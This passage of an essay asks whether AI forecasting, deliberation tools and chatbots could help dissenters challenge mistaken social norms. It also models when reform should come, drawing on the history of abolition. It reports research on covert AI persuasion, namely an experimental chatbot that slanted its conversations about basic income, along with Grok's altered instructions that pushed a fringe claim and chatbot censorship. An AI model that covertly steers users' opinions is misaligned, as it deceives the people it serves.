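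These tournaments test forecasts over weeks or months. ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after the system submits its forecasts, and half of the questions come from data series such as share prices. No AI system has a comparable record over decades, because none has existed long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute also held a tournament on risks to human survival, partly to learn whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers, and all 38 are short-term questions.

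Most tournament questions are about what will happen, whereas a reformer asks what will happen *if* a norm changes. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had probably improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

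Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments usually shorten prison sentences when crime is already falling. The correct answer to "If the government shortens sentences, will crime be lower in three years?" is then probably yes, even if shorter sentences do nothing to reduce crime. A reformer needs to compare two futures that start from the same present, one with the change and one without, but only one of them will happen. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study how well AI makes this comparison. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they can observe both futures.

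Unprecedented events also remain difficult to predict. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, during the year. AI then solved one. A society that gives up an ancient norm often faces the same difficulty, because few past cases resemble its own.

### What to ask an AI forecaster

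In the care-home example, the minister might have asked how many more residents would fall in the first year if every home unlocked its doors. An AI system could probably give a useful answer, because many homes already leave their doors unlocked and record falls, and researchers have tested such forecasts over periods that long. If the estimate had a wide range, the minister would know to try the change in a few homes first. Similar questions include whether shorter sentences raise reoffending within two years and whether a cash payment keeps girls in school.

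Suppose the minister had asked instead how a ban on locking people up would change the way the country treated its old and disabled citizens fifty years later. An AI system would give an answer that might sound just as confident. But the country would have few past cases to learn from, hardly any with measured results, and no one could check the answer until the fifty years had passed. Henrich's claim that monogamy reduces crime raises the same difficulty. Researchers can study what unmarried young men do this year, but a society that gave up monogamy would also change how parents raise sons, who inherits property and what people expect of marriage.

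Governments can make some of these questions easier to answer by introducing a reform in stages and choosing at random which towns go first. The remaining towns then serve as the control group that Britain lacked in 1833. Vivalt suggests concentrating research on the effects that AI forecasts with the least confidence, especially where the answer could change a decision. Staged trials would work well for phone bans and night staffing, but a staged trial of abolition would have required the government to deliberately leave some people enslaved as the control group.

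## Whether AI would give dissenters a hearing

Forecasts help a reformer only once other people are willing to consider the reform, and many dissenters never get that hearing. Benjamin Lay, the Quaker who stabbed a Bible in protest, had seen slavery up close as a merchant in Barbados. After moving to Pennsylvania in the early 1730s, he refused to eat or wear anything that slaves had produced. He once stood in the snow outside a Quaker meeting with a bare foot to show how slaves had to work in winter, and he briefly took a slaveholding couple's child so that the parents would learn how African families felt. Quakers needed approval from the society's overseers to publish a book. Lay published his attack on slaveholders without it, and in 1738 the Quakers disowned him. He died in February 1759, a few months after Philadelphia's yearly meeting had turned against slave trading.

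Suppose Lay's fellow Quakers had used an AI system built to find common ground. They already had a human procedure for this, in which a clerk listens to the discussion and, instead of holding a vote, writes a minute that those present can accept. In 1696 the yearly meeting had advised members in such a minute not to encourage the import of more slaves and to bring the ones they owned to worship. In 1738 an AI system would probably have written something similar, perhaps adding that owners should be kind. Most owners could have accepted that statement, but it would have left out Lay's main claim, that no Christian could own another person.

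### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people would reach agreement if they could discuss things freely and rationally. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works as follows:

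1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four winners.
4. The members rank these four statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
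5. Each member privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
6. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, the members rank them, and each member then chooses between the best revised statement and the original winner.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers had one member in each of 75 groups write a statement for the others, with a bonus if the group preferred it. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Outside judges thought the machine's statements were clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's.

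The researchers also measured how much the minority influenced the machine's statements, using software that places a text on a line between agreement and disagreement. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the statement revised after the critiques. If the majority's opinions are at +1 on the line and the minority's at −1, the first statement is at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28. The critiques moved the statement towards the minority, but it stayed on the majority's side.

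People's own opinions moved too. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points, but it did not grow in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The initial majority gained members in about 30 per cent of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Some minority views gained support, however. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Imprisonment is one of the practices Williams suspects of being catastrophically wrong.

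These results are encouraging for dissenters who already have a fair number of allies, but Lay had few. One dissenter makes up 20 per cent of a group of five but only half a per cent of a meeting of 200, so a statement that gave him exactly his share of influence could leave out his view. The enslaved people were not members of the meeting, so their opinions would have had no weight.

### Agreement as a target

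The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded to the experiments in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suspect that participants trusted the machine partly because they thought it was objective and did not understand the choices behind it, such as how it ranks statements. Later experiments with AI facilitators in group discussions give some support to this worry. Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, mainly because they found those discussions inclusive, but neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. The facilitators also shifted some of the groups' charity allocations by up to 5.5 percentage points.

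The voting rule matters a great deal to minorities. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, call the machine's voting rule "inherently majoritarian". If the language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the rule selects the insult even if only 51 per cent of the group prefer it, and only slightly.

One proposal would give every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30 per cent of the voters could block a statement if all its members preferred the same 70 per cent or more of the possible statements to it. In a meeting of 100 people, Lay alone could have blocked only the 1 per cent of statements he liked least, such as one declaring that slaves were happy. But if 60 of the 100 owned slaves, they could have blocked any statement to which they all preferred the same 40 per cent or more of the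 possible statements, and that would surely have included a condemnation of slavery. The veto protects a minority from the statements it hates most, but it doesn't get the minority's own view into the result, and it protects slaveholders as well as dissenters.

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra objects to making agreement the goal. He points out that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand their opponents. In the standard procedure, participants read only the group statements, not one another's opinions, so Lay's neighbours could have completed it without seeing a sentence he had written. Yet the participants who did read one another's opinions came no closer to agreement, so passing on Lay's words might not have persuaded anyone either.

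Tessler, Evans and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the machine, reviewed its prospects in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (January 2026). They accept that a different voting rule could give minorities more influence. They also warn that the machine may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and suggest letting participants see and correct its predictions.

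One proposal for large groups is to work in stages. A thousand people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and then combine the results. People could check each stage, which makes the process more transparent, but dissenters scattered across many tables might go unheard. If ten people out of the thousand share Lay's view and sit at ten different tables, each is outnumbered nine to one, and the view may disappear at the first stage. If all ten sit together, their table's statement will contain only that view. The Germantown protest had to pass through similar stages, from a local Quaker meeting to the yearly one, and got no further.

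### How alternatives could fade

Many people already ask chatbots for information and advice. If chatbots learn opinions from their users and repeat the common ones, unusual opinions could gradually disappear without anyone suppressing them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes this process with a mathematical model.

One AI and N − 1 users are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps receiving new but imperfect evidence. The AI combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and tells everyone the result. Each user gives the AI's answer a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means that she trusts it as much as her own belief. She treats the answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of her own earlier opinion, and so becomes too confident. The AI then learns from her excessive confidence. The group settles on a false answer,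 however much new evidence arrives, if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4, so the group gets stuck. With both weights at 0.05, it is 0.25, and the group finds the truth. The result depends heavily on how the AI combines opinions. If the AI took a plain average, with λ₁ equal to 1/(N − 1), the left side would be just λ₂, and the group would get stuck only if users trusted the AI more than themselves.

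The researchers also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model. The copies held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised what the 100 had told it. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and copies of one model may agree more quickly than people.

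The evidence from real users is weaker. The researchers studied about 840,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It also covers only what people chose to discuss with a chatbot, and they may hold unusual moral views that they never mention there.

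Vishakh Padmakumar and He He showed more directly how a model can make people's arguments alike. They asked people to write argumentative essays alone or with one of two OpenAI models. Essays written with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, were more alike than essays written alone, while GPT-3, which lacked that training, did not have this effect. The sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as before, so the similarity came from the text the model added. This fits the earlier point that training on raters' preferences can suppress opinions a model has learned.

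A model can also widen the range of arguments in a discussion if its developers design it to. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a chatbot did this even when participants knew it was an AI.

### Who controls the channel

Lay could bypass the Quaker overseers because Franklin owned a press and was willing to print his book. A dissenter who depends on chatbots needs a developer, and sometimes a government, to let her view appear.

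China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. DeepSeek's chatbot has refused to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, and found that the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. But censors lose some control when a company lets people download its model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on censored topics and released the new version, though most people in China still use the official apps.

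Private developers have similar power over their own products. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Somebody with access had edited a few lines of text and given a fringe claim a hearing that Lay could never have hoped for.

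Users quickly noticed what Grok was doing. Velez and colleagues tested whether a subtler effort would work better, using a chatbot they built and 3,160 American voters they recruited. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved other participants by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the subtle approach would have made a difference of 1 percentage point, and the open argument 21.

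The covert version had few opportunities to persuade because it mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four in ten participants never saw the subject raised, although the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested questions to encourage it. Participants also rated this version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A developer who trained a model specifically to persuade, or slanted its answers on many subjects for years, might have more effect.

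The experiment tested adding arguments to conversations, whereas censors mostly remove them. People may notice a chatbot that keeps mentioning basic income, but they are less likely to notice one that never mentions a particular objection to it. Velez and colleagues' results are therefore reassuring about covert propaganda but provide little evidence about covert omission.

Dissenters would have few opportunities to be heard through AI, because someone who takes a norm for granted has no reason to ask a chatbot whether it is wrong. A slave owner in 1738 might have asked for advice on tobacco prices, and an assistant that answered only his question would not have mentioned the abolitionist Benjamin Lay. Campaigners would still have had to make slavery a subject of public discussion first, as abolitionists later did with print and petitions.

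### Dissenters or vested interests

Once a conversation about a norm begins, AI can argue very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policies. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

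The AI systems won mostly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners were poor at noticing which claims were false. The effects also faded, from a shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among people the researchers contacted again.

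An AI could have given Lay, a difficult man with an unpopular cause, the help of a champion debater who never lost patience. It could also have helped people who could not write English to tell their own stories. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human persuader.

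But slave owners could have used the same system. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models from four leading American developers were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, so no single company controls this ability. If both sides can argue equally well, the side that reaches more people has the advantage. Suppose each conversation moves a person by 10 points, and dissenters reach 2 per cent of the public while a vested interest reaches 20 per cent. Average opinion then moves 1.8 points towards the vested interest. A vested interest that doesn't check its facts has a greater advantage, because it can make more claims in the same time.

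Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, but could also strengthen already powerful people or the companies that decide which positions their models argue for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related criticism that proposals to use AI to find points of agreement tend to overlook organised factions competing for power. The planters' committees were factions of this kind, and they would not have given a Habermas Machine their honest opinions and waited for the result.

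AI will probably help dissenters more than vested interests with making a case, because dissenters start with much less money for research, writing and translation. But vested interests are likely to gain more when it comes to spreading their case, since they can pay for access to an audience and sometimes control the channel. AI therefore helps dissenters most when people are already discussing the norm and anyone can join the discussion cheaply.

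### Designs that favour a hearing

The simplest improvement to a system like the Habermas Machine would be to report the minority's reasons separately from the group statement. Courts already do this. In 1896 the US Supreme Court allowed states to segregate railway carriages, and Justice John Marshall Harlan alone dissented. The court published his reasons with its decision, so lawyers could cite them for the next 58 years, until the court rejected segregation in schools. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the Habermas Machine highlight disagreement.

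A group could then use one rule for deciding what to do and a much less strict one for deciding what to publish. Even a single member might get an objection into the report if she gave a reason that nobody had answered. Some of these objections would be false alarms, but publishing a false alarm does far less harm than acting on it. The system would have to combine duplicates and put the objections with the best evidence first to keep the list readable.

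Dissenters also need to know how the system has used their words. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. If each sentence of the group statement linked to the opinions behind it, a member like Lay could see that the system had turned his demand to free slaves into "concern about the treatment of slaves." The group should also invite testimony from outsiders whom the norm affects.

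For ordinary chatbots, Velez and colleagues recommend that outside auditors regularly ask the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. To catch omissions, the auditors would need a list of known objections to current norms and would have to check whether a chatbot mentions them when relevant. They could compare models from several countries, since a government that forbids a subject at home usually cannot forbid it everywhere.

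If the minute of Lay's meeting had reported dissent separately, it might have advised Friends to be kind to their slaves and then added that one member believed they had no right to own anyone. Lay later asked Franklin, who owned slaves, "With What Right?" In 1757 Franklin drafted a will that would free two of his slaves.

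## Weighing late correction against premature reform

Once dissenters have persuaded people that a norm may be wrong, they must all decide whether to change it now or wait for better evidence. Every year of waiting does harm if the norm is wrong, but a society that changes a sound norm gives up something useful and may struggle to get it back. Simple arithmetic shows how the choice depends on when better evidence will arrive, and AI might help it arrive sooner.

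### A small model

Suppose a norm has probability *p* of being wrong. Keeping a wrong norm does *H* units of harm a year, and dropping a sound one does *L* units a year. Evidence settles the question after *d* years, and restoring a sound norm takes *r* years more. The expected harm is

- *pHd* if the society waits for the evidence, and
- (1 − *p*)*L*(*d* + *r*) if it reforms now.

The table uses *p* = 0.6, *H* = 100, *L* = 20 and *r* = 15, except where a row gives another number.

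| Case | Waiting | Reforming now |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence takes 10 years | 600 | 200 |
| Evidence takes 2 years | 120 | 136 |
| Evidence takes 10 years, and the norm is probably sound (*p* = 0.3) | 300 | 350 |
| Evidence takes 10 years, and dropping a sound norm does three times the harm (*L* = 60) | 600 | 600 |
| Evidence takes 2 years, and restoring the norm takes only 1 (*r* = 1) | 120 | 24 |

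If evidence takes ten years to arrive, reforming now is much better than waiting, despite a 40 per cent chance that the norm is sound. If it takes two years, waiting is slightly better. The break-even point is about 2.3 years. Faster evidence can therefore justify a short delay, as a traditionalist would advise. The society still benefits, because getting the evidence in two years instead of ten lowers the expected harm of its better option from 200 to 120.

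AI could also change *p*. In the earlier example of 1,000 norms, accepting weaker evidence lowered the share of condemnations that were correct from two in three to fewer than one in three. With a ten-year wait, reforming now is better only if *p* is above one in three. An AI system that flags many more norms without improving the evidence could therefore make waiting better than immediate reform.

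Suppose a vested interest resists reform for 40 years after the evidence is complete. Cutting *d* from 10 years to 2 then shortens the total delay only from 50 years to 42. Dissenters might save more time by starting their campaign early. If the 40 years of resistance begin when the campaign does, a campaign that starts immediately ends the practice in year 40, and even evidence that takes 10 years is complete 30 years before the law changes. This works only if the campaign can begin to wear down opponents before the evidence is complete.

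### What breaks the model

Anyone who agrees with Burke or Chesterton will say that *L* is larger than it looks, because an old norm may do good that nobody can explain. The table shows that a ten-year wait is better only if *L* exceeds 60 or restoring the norm takes more than 65 years. Some losses are that bad. A society can go back to soaking cassava within a season, but it can't cure the people whose legs are already paralysed.

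The model also assumes that evidence arrives on the same date whatever the society does. But people often learn what effects a norm had only when someone drops it, so a society that waits for evidence may wait indefinitely. Opponents of reform can also lengthen *d*, as the slave trade's defenders did when they asked Parliament to hear more witnesses.

Harm is also not always the same from year to year. American slavery grew, so it did more harm in its later years than in its earlier ones. Someone also has to choose *p*. A planter who put the chance that slavery was wrong at 5 per cent would calculate an expected harm of 50 from waiting ten years and 475 from reforming now. He could do the arithmetic correctly and still be badly wrong, because the bias Anderson describes had already affected his estimate of *p*.

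### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call the benefit of postponing a decision until more is known *option value*. Suppose that unlocking the care homes requires alterations that cost 60 units, which nobody can recover. The alterations are worth 100 units if locking residents in is wrong and nothing if it is acceptable. If the chance that it is wrong is 60 per cent, acting now gains 0.6 × 100 − 60 = 0 on average. If the government instead waits a year for the answer and loses 10 units of benefit, it spends the money only if the practice is wrong, and gains 0.6 × (90 − 60) = 18 on average. Waiting stops being worthwhile once a year's delay reduces the benefit by 40 units.

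Pindyck (1998) applies this reasoning to pollution in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A power company that has to install filters can't get its money back, which is a reason for the government to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and a ruined ecosystem may never recover, which is a reason to act early, as economists had pointed out in the 1970s. Because one kind of irreversibility favors waiting and the other favors acting early, uncertainty alone doesn't show that waiting is better.

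In Pindyck's simplest model, the government should act once the harm from each unit of pollution reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require. Here γ is the positive solution of

½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − ρ = 0,

where σ measures how much the harm fluctuates, α is its average growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, no average growth and fluctuations of 20 per cent a year, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice as large before the government acts. With fluctuations of 10 per cent, it need be only 1.4 times as large. The uncertainty in this model never ends, yet the government does not wait for ever. A society that promised to reform only when everyone was certain might never act.

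For moral reforms, it matters a great deal which mistake people can undo, acting too late or acting too soon. Each further year of slavery killed people, while abolition mostly threatened to cost planters money, which Parliament could and did repay. Keeping options open was therefore a poor reason to delay abolition, but it is a much better reason to test a new way of preparing cassava before recommending it to a whole country.

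### Why good reforms fail to start

A reform can fail even if most voters would gain from it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) give an example in *Resistance to Reform*. Out of 100 voters, 40 know that a reform will make them £20 better off. Among the other 60, 20 will gain £20 and 40 will lose £20, but nobody knows which. Each of the 60 would lose about £6.70 on average, so they can all vote against the reform without being timid or irrational. The reform then fails, although 60 of the 100 voters would have gained.

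Uncertainty can also help a bad reform to pass. Suppose 10 voters are sure to gain £30, while among the other 90, 20 will gain £30 and 70 will lose £6.70. Each of the 90 can expect to gain about £1.50, so everyone votes in favour and 70 people end up worse off. But those 70 then know they have lost and can vote to repeal the reform. When voters reject a good reform, they don't find out who would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that the uncertainty favours the status quo. They mention South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's firmest defender.

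AI could help here by forecasting how each voter would fare, but forecasts for individuals turned out badly in the Fragile Families study. The theory explains little about slavery, since the planters knew that they would lose and the enslaved could not vote. It fits foot-binding better, since a mother might have believed that most girls would be better off without it and still have feared that her own daughter would be among those who never found a husband.

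One way round the problem is to reform in steps. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, compare sudden and gradual reform in a model based on post-communist Eastern Europe. They find that gradual packages can be easier to start, and that the early steps should create groups who will support the later ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that gradual reform may be harder to reverse because people invest in response to it. Supporters of sudden reform also want to prevent reversal and, according to *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, hope that speed will constrain the next government. *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, which simulates economic growth in the region, finds that even a fairly small chance of reversal favours gradual reform.

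These findings concern economic policy, but they help explain what was wrong with the gradual abolition laws. Pennsylvania's law, for example, benefited only children not yet born, who could do nothing to defend it for twenty years. If the state had freed some adults first, they could have petitioned to free the rest.

### Heyrick against the gradualists

In May 1823 Thomas Buxton asked the House of Commons to free all children born to enslaved mothers after a certain date. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he did not want to free the adults, because "the slave is not ripe for liberty". He admitted that this was a vicious circle, in which slavery damaged people and the damage became the reason for keeping them enslaved. He said that similar laws were working peacefully in Ceylon and in Colombia, which also taxed inheritances to buy adults their freedom. He was wrong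 when he told the House that slavery had already died out in New York, where the latest census had counted thousands of enslaved people.

The government thought even this plan went too far. Canning, the foreign secretary, told the Commons in 1824 that slavery was nearly as old as the Flood and that nobody should expect to end it after thirty years of discussion. He argued that promising freedom to the next generation would make life intolerable for the present one. He wanted enslaved people to become Christians, marry, save money and buy their own freedom, and he thought any improvement had to come through their masters. If he had to choose between permanent slavery and immediate abolition, he thought he might have to "prefer things remaining as they are".

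Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, replied to such arguments the same year in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*, which called gradual abolition "the very master-piece of Satanic policy." When gradualists compared freedom to a banquet that might kill a starving man, she answered that nobody thinks a man should be rescued gradually from a shark. She argued that outrage fades, so the best time to end a wrong is when people have just understood it, and that a campaign that accepts one more year of slavery will find it easier to accept another. She also argued that asking for less had not softened the planters, who were as furious about gradual plans as about immediate ones, and that a plan like Buxton's would give freedom only to people who had never been slaves.

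She was right about the planters, who resisted even mild reforms. Her claim about fading outrage is harder to judge. Parliament's 1792 resolution to end the slave trade gradually came to nothing, as an MP later complained in Hansard, but public feeling against slavery was stronger in 1833 than in 1823. Her evidence on safety was implausible. Relying on Clarkson, she wrote that not one of more than 500,000 freed people, many of them in Saint-Domingue, had behaved badly. But Haiti's new rulers had massacred the remaining French inhabitants in 1804, though only after France had sent an army to retake the colony. She also gave no evidence for her claim that slavery would end if a tenth of the British gave up West Indian sugar.

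Rough arithmetic supports her on the main point. If the 800,000 people enslaved in the British colonies had lived another 20 years on average, Buxton's plan would have allowed about 16 million more person-years of slavery. Parliament rejected the plan, and slavery and apprenticeship had ended by 1838, after about 12 million person-years. The enslaved may therefore have been better off because the gradual plan failed, unless Parliament would later have sped it up, as New York did with its own law.

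Buxton called slavery a crime and Canning said that Parliament abhorred it, so neither side in this dispute was waiting to find out whether it was wrong. They disagreed about what sudden freedom would do, and better evidence on that question could have helped. It might have persuaded Buxton, though it would not have persuaded the planters.

### France, 1794 to 1802

The French had tried immediate abolition thirty years earlier. Éduscol's *Le rétablissement de l’esclavage* (2021), a page from the French education ministry, describes how the revolutionary Convention abolished slavery in all French colonies on 4 February 1794, without compensating owners. Its commissioner in Saint-Domingue had already freed the slaves there. The law took effect only in Saint-Domingue, Guadeloupe and Guiana. Britain occupied Martinique and maintained slavery there, and the planters of Réunion and Mauritius refused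 to obey.

Napoleon Bonaparte took power in 1799 with the support of men with money in the colonies. In 1802 he kept slavery where it had survived and restored it in Guadeloupe and Guiana. According to Girard, in *Napoléon voulait-il rétablir l’esclavage en Haïti ?*, Napoleon gave in to pressure from planters over Réunion and Mauritius. Historians estimate that the French killed or deported 6,000 to 10,000 people in Guadeloupe. France did not abolish slavery again until 1848.

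Réunion's history casts doubt on the view, which Éduscol reports most French politicians held in 1802, that the abolition of 1794 was a beautiful dream that had come too soon. According to Portail esclavage Réunion's *Abolition slavery*, the colony's rulers argued that justice itself required abolition to be very gradual. They suspended the slave trade and encouraged owners to free individuals, but slavery lasted there until 1848, as it did in Guadeloupe. The people of Réunion gained nothing from this caution except that they escaped the reconquest. France never managed to restore slavery in Saint-Domingue, which had held more than half of all the people enslaved in the French colonies.

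The model assumes that only mistaken reforms are reversed, but the French case shows that correct ones can be too. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that opponents will undo a correct reform and restore the wrong norm for 46 years, the time from 1802 to 1848. This adds 0.6 × 0.25 × 100 × 46 = 690 to the expected harm of reforming now, which is enough to make a ten-year wait look better. But this risk favours waiting only if a later reform would be less likely to be reversed, and in 1794 the Convention had little reason to expect that.

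Compensation might have made the reform safer. Britain paid its slave owners in the 1830s and France paid its own after 1848, and neither country restored slavery. The United States paid almost nothing in 1865 and didn't restore it either, but it had just defeated the slaveholders in a war.

### Prohibition

The American ban on alcohol is a better example of a reform that people came to regret. Drinkers broke the law openly, criminals sold them poisonous liquor, and the authorities locked up many people, as *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* calls the ban both a success and a failure. Problem drinking and deaths from cirrhosis fell in its early years, but many Americans found the loss of freedom intolerable. The amendment that imposed the ban is the only one the country has repealed.

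Economists have since tried to measure Prohibition's effect on drinking without official sales figures. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel estimate from deaths, mental illness and crime that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) found only a modest effect, and possibly even an increase. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) concluded that the ban had cut cirrhosis by 10 to 20 per cent. Miron worked on all three studies. If seventy years were not enough to settle whether a nationwide ban reduced drinking, *d* can be very long even for a question of fact.

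Voters supported repealing Prohibition without these studies because they had seen thirteen years of crime and corruption for themselves. Their decision also rested partly on how much they valued the freedom to drink, which no estimate of cirrhosis deaths could have measured.

### Who pays for the wait

The model adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. This matters little in the care homes, because the residents bear both risks. If locking them in is wrong, they suffer while the minister waits, and if it protects them, they fall when he unlocks the doors. He can reasonably compare the two harms and choose the smaller.

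Slavery was different because those who decided to wait risked nothing by it, and some of them made money every year the wait continued. The Commons resolved in 1823 to prepare enslaved people for civil rights as soon as this was compatible with their own well-being, the safety of the colonies and "a fair and equitable consideration of the interests of private property". No MP spoke against the resolution, and enslaved people had no vote. Heyrick thought it a mistake even to weigh the claims of the enslaved against the interests of their owners. If a thief has kept someone's inheritance for years, the rightful heir's claim does not shrink because returning it would ruin the thief.

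Reformers can also harm other people. The campaigners for Prohibition were mostly not the people who went blind from bad liquor, and the deputies in Paris who voted for abolition did not have to face Bonaparte's troops in Guadeloupe. But these cases support delay less than a traditionalist might hope. The people of Guadeloupe fought to keep their freedom, which suggests they thought the risk worth taking. When the victims of a norm can say whether they would rather wait for reform, their answer should count for much more than that of people who will be comfortable either way.

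A government that delays a reform could at least see that the people harmed by the delay are compensated. Owners wanted £64 million for giving up their slaves, and Heyrick replied that compensation was due first to the enslaved, for years of unpaid work. If Parliament had required owners to pay wages from the day it condemned slavery, delay would have cost them money, and fewer of them would have recommended it.

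Unlike the owners of sugar estates, an AI system that advised on timing would have no property to protect. But it would still need to estimate *H*, and the people who suffer most from a norm often leave the fewest records. It could easily produce a precise figure for the owners' losses and a vague one for everyone else's.

### Trials, sunset clauses and local experiments

Some reforms can be tried in part of a country first. Suppose half the towns, chosen at random, drop a norm, and comparing them with the rest settles the question in three years instead of ten. With the original numbers, the expected harm is 90 in the towns that wait and 72 in those that change, or 162 in all. If the evidence still takes ten years without a comparison, the expected harm is 600 from waiting everywhere and 200 from reforming everywhere. A trial also shows who gains and who loses, so voters of the kind Fernandez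 and Rodrik describe no longer have to guess. But it could still miss a harm as slow as cassava poisoning.

A sunset clause, which Williams recommends, mainly reduces *r*. If restoring a sound norm takes one year instead of 15, the expected harm of reforming now falls from 200 to 88, even when the evidence takes ten years to arrive. But the clause also gives opponents a second chance to defeat a good reform. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they block renewal and keep a wrong norm in place for another 40 years, the expected harm rises by 240, which is more than the clause's reduction of 112. Sunset clauses therefore suit reforms without rich opponents. A temporary abolition of slavery, for example, would have encouraged planters to wait for it to expire.

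Where a vested interest is strong, it may be better to put the expiry date on the old norm. Parliament could have declared in 1823 that the colonial slave laws would lapse in 1830 unless both Houses renewed them. The planters would then have needed to win a vote to keep slavery, and it would have ended if the House of Lords had postponed the question as it usually did.

A local experiment can start in any place that is willing or obliged to go first, even if that place isn't chosen at random. Canning chose Trinidad because it had no elected assembly to object. The government's order banned the whipping of women, took the whip out of the fields, set up a savings bank, and let enslaved people buy their freedom. Canning said he feared how free people would behave, but the order only made slavery milder, so it could not test that fear. He also set no date for judging the results and didn't oblige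 Jamaica to follow them. If he had freed everyone in Trinidad instead, Britain would have had some evidence about immediate emancipation ten years before Antigua provided it.

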